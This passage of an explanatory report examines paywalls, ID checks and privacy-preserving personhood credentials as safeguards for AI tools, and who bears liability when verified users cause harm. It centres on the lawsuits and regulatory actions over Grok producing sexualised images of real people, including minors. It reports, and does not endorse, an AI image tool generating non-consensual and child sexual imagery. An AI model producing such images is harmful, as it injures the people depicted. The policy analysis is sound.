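H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The phone also proves that it used the secret in Ana's credential, so she cannot invent a new number. The image editor gets the same pseudonym each time Ana signs up and can refuse her if it has banned her before. A different website gets a different pseudonym, so the two companies cannot compare their lists to find her. Friedman and Resnick's "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier works on the same principle.

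| What the user provides | What the company learns | Can it enforce one account per person? | Can it help police find the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passport and selfie | Name, date of birth, face and document number | Yes, if it keeps a record | Yes |
| Proof of being over 18 | That the user is an adult | No | Not from the proof |
| A personhood credential | That the user has one credential, and a pseudonym for this site | Largely | Not from the credential |
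| A personhood credential with a sealed name | The same, plus an encrypted name it cannot read | Largely | Yes, if the keyholder opens it |

A company that collects less information about its users has less to give the police. If Ana makes a fake nude of a colleague, the company that runs the image editor can ban her but cannot identify her from the credential. Her payment card, IP address or uploaded photographs might still identify her.

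To restore some traceability, Ana's phone could encrypt her name so that only an independent keyholder, perhaps acting on a court order, could read it. But users would have to trust the keyholder, and a dissident might have good reason not to trust one in their own country.

Personhood credentials also have weaknesses that better mathematics cannot fix. If an image editor accepts credentials from five issuers, one person might get a credential from each and open five accounts. Somebody who has no interest in AI might rent out their credential for $20, and a banned user could get a replacement account for that price. If issuers hand out a new secret whenever someone loses a phone, a banned user can get one by pretending to have lost theirs. If the company bans Ana by mistake, she cannot simply open another account, so she needs a way to appeal without revealing her name.

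These credentials can still exclude people. People may be unable to get one from a passport office without documents, or to use one without a suitable phone. An issuer that accepts other evidence could include more people, but it would have to prevent them from registering twice. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, does this by scanning people's irises, which raises its own privacy concerns.

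AI products already use some related methods. When a request is too demanding for a phone, Apple sends it to its Private Cloud Compute servers with a single-use token. The tokens rely on blind signatures, which let Apple approve a token without seeing the number that will later identify it, so the server can confirm that a request is authorised without learning which user sent it. Kagi, a paid search engine, uses a similar system called Privacy Pass to keep subscribers' searches from being linked to their accounts. A company can therefore charge for a feature without knowing which customer is using it, but it loses the traceability that defenders of Grok's paywall emphasised.

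Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers a zero-knowledge proof as an alternative in its identity verification rules. Both reject digital IDs, including mobile driving licences, many of which can already share a user's age without their name or address. The ChatGPT age check gives OpenAI similarly limited information, but users still have to show Persona their face or document and trust it to delete the images.

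A personhood credential would help an image-editing service stop banned users from returning. It would be much less useful for hacking tools restricted to vetted users, because a lab that cannot identify an applicant cannot ask their employer whether they have permission to attack a server.

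## Who is responsible when a paying or verified user causes harm?

When a subscriber uses an AI tool to make a fake nude of a colleague, the company that runs the tool can say the subscriber broke its rules and give the police the subscriber's name and card details. The colleague's lawyer can reply that the company took the money, knew who the customer was and kept the feature running. A paywall or identity check can therefore shift responsibility to the user or strengthen the case against the company.

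| The company's records | What the company can argue | What the victim can argue |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted terms | The user promised not to do this | The company foresaw the abuse |
| A declared purpose | The user lied to get access | The company approved the application |
| A name and payment card | The police can pursue the user | The company could have banned the user earlier |
| A subscription fee | The fee was for a lawful service | The company profited from the abuse |

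### What users agree to

Security professionals who apply for Daybreak must give OpenAI accurate information about themselves and their work and be willing to answer more questions after approval. If an approved user attacks a competitor's server, OpenAI can cite its rule against testing systems without permission.

OpenAI's contract for biology research goes further by including an indemnity clause. If a laboratory broke the terms and a victim won $1 million from OpenAI, the laboratory might have to reimburse OpenAI. The clause moves the cost to the laboratory only if the laboratory can pay, and victims can still sue OpenAI because they didn't sign the contract.

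Ordinary users accept terms with much less attention, and American courts do not always enforce them. xAI has relied on its terms mainly to control where and how people can sue. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* reports that in August 2026 a California judge refused to enforce those terms in the privacy case *Skaggs v. X.AI*. The judge found that neither Grok's sign-up page nor its chat screen gave clear enough notice to form a contract. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*, notes that the judge thought a regular user with an account should expect some terms to apply. xAI still lost because it had not displayed its terms conspicuously.

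Paying for a subscription did not bind one user to xAI's terms. Devin Rose bought a $30 monthly subscription to SuperGrok and later sued over automatic renewals. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026), xAI wanted to move the dispute to arbitration, a private alternative to court, but a judge refused in October. xAI had relied on the free account Rose opened four months before paying, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a clear notice on the payment page would have bound him. A paywall gives a company a good opportunity to show such a notice.

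Terms of service can also restrict victims. Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports that xAI sued Ashley St Clair in Texas, arguing that she had broken its terms by suing the company in New York. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reports that in July a New York judge refused to halt the transfer of a suit, apparently St Clair's, over nude pictures made by Grok to Texas. Terms like these make it harder for a victim to sue the company, and they don't make the person who requested the pictures any more accountable.

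### Section 230 and who made the picture

American websites are generally not liable for what their users post. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of material someone else provided. If a user makes a fake nude with another tool and posts it on X, X can normally claim this immunity.

The immunity does not cover material that the company helped create, so a picture made by Grok may fall outside it. A defence lawyer could compare Grok to photo-editing software, since the user chooses the photograph and writes the request. But Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) argues that the user controls none of the steps by which the model turns visual static into a picture, and that the photographs were lawful until Grok altered them.

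Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expected the case to test how far Section 230 reaches, but no court appears to have ruled on that question in a suit over Grok's images. The closest ruling concerns advertisements for a share scam. Atkins (2026), in *AI Tools May 'Disrobe' Meta Of Section 230 Shield, Judge Says*, reported that a California judge found a factual dispute over whether Meta's AI tools had materially contributed to the advertisements. The law firm Katten, in its *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), discusses a ruling in *Bouck v. Meta* that let claims proceed on the theory that generative tools can make a platform a "creator" of unlawful content. Katten cautions that the judge had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true and that other courts do not have to follow the decision.

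Charging a subscription does not remove Section 230 immunity. Goldman's *Section 230 Ends Lawsuit by Twitter Premium Subscriber* describes a May 2026 ruling that the law barred a paying X subscriber's claims over someone else's graphic post. Payment can matter more when the lawsuit is about the sale itself. Particle.news' *Judge Lets Social Casino Lawsuits Against Apple, Google, Meta Proceed* describes a ruling that the three companies were not acting as publishers when they processed payments for allegedly illegal casino apps. The companies could appeal immediately. A victim of a paying Grok user might similarly argue that X sold an unlawful service, but this argument is untested.

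Companies that lose a Section 230 argument may now have to defend the rest of the case before they can appeal. In August 2026, the federal appeals court for California and other western states dismissed Meta's immediate appeal in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (opinion by Nguyen, 2026). If the Grok cases continue in California, the plaintiffs may therefore obtain internal records sooner, possibly including the missing figures on how much abuse came from paying users.

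### The class actions against xAI

The first class action over Grok's images, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, was filed on 23 January, two weeks after the paywall. In Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), the lawyers argue that xAI responded to the abuse by charging for it. They say that X did not let non-paying users generate images in replies until 24 December, and they compare the period before the paywall to a "free trial". They also quote the refusal message that invited users to subscribe.

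The lawyers also argue that the paywall did not slow the requests, citing an estimate that Grok was still making 1,500 sexualised deepfakes an hour on 9 January. But Genevieve Oh counted 7,751 sexualised images an hour two days earlier. If the two figures are comparable, the rate had fallen by about 80%, though X also appears to have added a filter on 9 January, which may explain part of the fall. The figures support the claim that abuse continued behind the paywall, but they don't show that the paywall made no difference.

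KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that Grok altered photographs of three of the four current plaintiffs in the first five days of January, when the feature was free, so at least those three cases do not depend on the paywall. The fourth plaintiff says that her father used Grok to sexualise childhood pictures of her, which he did not share on X.

xAI asked the judge to move this case to Texas as well. It said that the three X users had twice clicked "Got it" on a notice about new terms and had kept using their accounts. Their lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshots of the sign-up pages, and that one plaintiff had joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later changes. In September, the judge refused to transfer the case or pause it, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

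Three young women and girls from Tennessee filed the second class action in March. A man they knew of had allegedly used their photographs to make sexual images, which he traded online. Their lawyers argue that the January paywall "merely ensures that xAI will profit" from abusive images of children. But the paywall played no part in that abuse, because the man made the images in 2025 through another company's app that ran on Grok. The lawyers also accuse xAI of using such apps to "outsource the liability" while still being paid for access.

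The Tennessee plaintiffs rely on several legal theories, on which a paywall has different effects.

A manufacturer can be liable for defective design if its product is unreasonably dangerous and a safer design was available. The lawyers list eleven safeguards they consider standard in the industry, including filters on requests and finished pictures and the removal of sexual material from training data, but the list has no payment or identity checks. The paywall may be of limited use as evidence, because a federal rule generally prevents plaintiffs from using a later precaution to prove that an earlier design was defective. Someone abused after 9 January would not face this obstacle, since the paywall was already in place.

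Masha's Law, a federal law, lets a victim of the production or distribution of child sexual abuse material claim $150,000 without proving the exact financial loss. That equals 5,000 monthly SuperGrok subscriptions at $30 each. In the class action against xAI, 1,000 victims would be entitled to $150 million if they won, and the lawyers expect the class to include thousands. The victims have to show that xAI acted knowingly. Moderation records would be stronger evidence of this than payment records, which identify the customer but don't show what the customer made.

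**Profiting from trafficking.** Another federal law lets victims sue anyone who knowingly benefits from a sex-trafficking venture. Congress exempted some of these claims from Section 230 in 2018, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court requires proof that the website's own conduct broke the trafficking law. A subscription fee could help prove that xAI benefited, but the plaintiffs would still have to prove what xAI knew and persuade a court that making a fake image of a child counts as a commercial sex act.

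The Tennessee plaintiffs' lawyers later expanded the case. Lieff Cabraser alleges that one new plaintiff's stepfather used Grok to turn a childhood photograph into about 7,000 explicit images. xAI reported the matter to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects such reports, but allegedly left out the generated images and the IP address used to make them. The lawyers say xAI then did not answer investigators' requests for the address, delaying the investigation for weeks.

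According to the same lawyers, the center found that police could not act on 90% of xAI's reports because the reports lacked information about the user. These are one side's allegations, but they point to a serious weakness in the traceability argument, since collecting a name or card number does not help the police unless the company gives it to them. A company that does not help identify a user also has a weaker claim that the user is responsible.

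A third proposed class action, filed in August, alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of child abuse (Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images*). Any such training would be xAI's own conduct, and a contract with users would be unlikely to excuse it. The known rulings in the suits over Grok's images concern where and when the cases should proceed, so no court has decided whether the paywall makes xAI more or less liable.

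### What American states have demanded

In January, California ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing non-consensual sexual images and gave it five days to respond, according to ConsumerAffairs' *California orders xAI's Grok to halt alleged deepfake abuse*. That month, 35 state attorneys general also wrote to the company. They acknowledged the role of "bad actors" but thought xAI had deliberately made explicit content part of its product, according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*.

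The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood* lists what the attorneys general wanted xAI to do: make Grok incapable of producing such images, remove existing ones, act against users who had made illegal ones, and let X users control whether Grok could edit their content. The attorneys general thus did not treat pursuing offenders as a substitute for output safeguards.

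Minnesota has gone further by making companies responsible for the tool itself. Since 1 August, it has banned apps and websites that let users create non-consensual sexual images, with fines of up to $500,000. xAI tried to block the law and failed, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) objects that the law is too broad because it reaches beyond dedicated nudifiers. That breadth also makes it relevant to a general image editor behind a paywall. Under such a law, a company whose tool makes these images has a poor defence if it relies on users' promises not to make them.

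### The European Union's two sets of rules

The EU's Digital Services Act puts duties on very large platforms such as X, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) explains that X must assess and reduce the systemic risks of its services, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children. X must assess major new features before launching them, so adding a paywall after an outcry cannot make up for a missing assessment.

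The European Commission opened an investigation into X on 26 January, 17 days after X introduced the paywall. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the Commission will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* identifies Articles 34 and 35 of the Act, which contain these duties, as the main ones at issue. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission does not appear to have announced a decision on Grok yet.

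Under this law, the Commission does not have to prove that X intended a particular picture or knew who requested it. X could cite the paywall as one of its measures, but would have to show that the measures together were reasonable and effective. The number of abusive images before and after the paywall would matter more than the number of users with a card on file.

The second set of rules concerns the AI system. Regulation 2026/1744, which amends the EU's AI Act, came into force on 27 July (ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools*). It bans AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, and the ban began to apply on 2 December (Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*). Breaking one of the AI Act's bans can lead to a fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever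 is higher.

According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), companies may not sell a system designed to make such images, or one that lacks reasonable safety measures to prevent them. The ban also covers "deployers", people who use AI systems in their work. The AI Act does not count private individuals as deployers when they use a system for personal purposes. Someone at home who uses AI to undress a colleague in a photograph may break a criminal law, but this ban mainly puts responsibility on the company that supplied the tool.

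Michael McNamara, a negotiator quoted in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, called the measure an "outright ban on AI nudification apps". The requirement for safety measures also covers general image editors such as Grok. A paywall or ID check alone would probably not meet this requirement, because customers who pay or verify their identity could still make the images. The authorities have had only a few days to apply the ban, so it is not yet clear which measures they will consider reasonable.

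The EU looks more favourably on access restrictions for other risks. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, lists staged access as an example of a safety measure for the most capable models. A developer can offer a model only to vetted users at first, then admit more people as it learns how they use it. The code also lists filters and training a model to refuse harmful requests, and it calls for measures that can withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them. It focuses on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a user's profession and employer can be useful information for vetting. It does not present payment as evidence that a user is trustworthy.

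### Ofcom's investigation in Britain

Ofcom opened its investigation three days after the paywall was introduced. The prime minister's spokesperson had already complained that the paywall made unlawful images a premium service, but this was not a legal finding. On 15 January, Ofcom welcomed X's new block on sexualised edits but kept the investigation open.

Under the Online Safety Act, X must take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering illegal content, including intimate image abuse, and remove such content quickly once it knows about it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that a breach can bring a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment companies or advertisers withdraw their services. A company that earns subscription income from a harmful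 feature would then lose some of that income and have less reason to keep the feature.

The UK's Online Safety Act covers the spread of illegal images on X better than their creation elsewhere. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reports that Ofcom could not include xAI in its investigation of X because the law limits Ofcom's power over images made by standalone chatbots. Grok's separate app and website also remained free to use, so neither the paywall nor the investigation dealt with abuse there.

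Ofcom found that some accounts could see pornography on X without passing an age check, under conditions unrelated to the Grok reports. X fixed the problem, and in October Ofcom dropped that part of the case without deciding whether X had broken the law. The rest of the case, which concerns illegal content, remains open, and Ofcom has not yet issued even a provisional finding against X.

### Has any regulator accepted these checks?

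No regulator appears to have accepted a paywall as an adequate safeguard against non-consensual sexual images. Ofcom, the European Commission, California and the 35 attorneys general all took action after X introduced one. They clearly thought action was still needed, although opening a case does not prove that the paywall was inadequate.

Regulators accept age checks for keeping children away from pornography. Ofcom allows services to check age by credit card, subject to conditions, and the Digital Services Act lists age verification among the measures a platform can take. Ofcom also dropped the child-protection part of the X case after the company improved its age checks. That is consistent with accepting such checks, though it was not a formal approval.

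The American government also relied on vetting in June 2026, when it let approved organisations use Mythos 5 before lifting its restrictions on the model. The rules on pornography and Mythos 5 concern who should have access, whereas a ban on non-consensual sexual images applies no matter who asks for them.

### Do companies use these checks to shift liability?

Companies that introduce these checks usually say they want to reduce abuse. X called paid access an extra layer of protection. OpenAI says asking for ID and a professional purpose helps it reduce misuse while offering powerful security tools to more defenders. Neither statement is strong evidence of motive, since a company mainly worried about lawsuits could say the same.

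There are signs that X introduced its paywall to avoid being sued, but the evidence is incomplete. Musk had warned that users who made illegal images would face the consequences, and X then restricted its reply feature to people with payment details. The Tennessee plaintiffs' lawyers also cite a post in which Musk defended Grok's "spicy" mode by comparing it to the contest between the VHS and Betamax video formats, apparently because more pornography was available on VHS. The post shows a commercial interest in sexual content, but not a motive to avoid lawsuits.

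A company's motive for adding checks does not determine whether they reduce abuse or only add to its customers' paperwork. In the Grok cases, the paywall has not yet freed xAI from liability, and it has given the plaintiffs a new argument about profit. OpenAI's indemnity clause shifts costs more directly, whatever the reason for the vetting that comes with it.

A court can hold a user responsible without reducing the company's responsibility. If a court awarded a victim $1 million and found the user 70% responsible and the company 30%, then in some American states the user would owe only $700,000 and the company only $300,000. In others, the victim could collect the full $1 million from the company if the user had no money. Identifying the user can reduce what the company owes in states that divide the damages, but may make little difference in states where the company can be made to pay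 the full amount.

Responsibility can also shift in practice long before a court rules. Reporting a user to the police may be a victim's quickest option, while a dispute over whether a lawsuit against the company belongs in California or Texas can take months. This is the strongest support for St Clair's complaint that the paywall burdened victims and the police, but victims would face much of this burden without a paywall too. In the Tennessee case, an anonymous Instagram user alerted one of the victims, and police arrested the man in December 2025, before X introduced the paywall.

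A company that doesn't check its users can still be sued. The expanded Tennessee case also names Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, whose open-weight models require neither payment nor ID. The plaintiffs object to its training data and weak safeguards, and allege that the company removed stronger restrictions because they were unpopular.

If courts treat user records as proof that a company knew of the abuse, companies may monitor less of what subscribers make while still collecting their fees. A duty to prevent foreseeable harm reduces the incentive to monitor less. Under the EU's new ban, for example, a company needs reasonable safety measures even if it has never looked at a customer's pictures.
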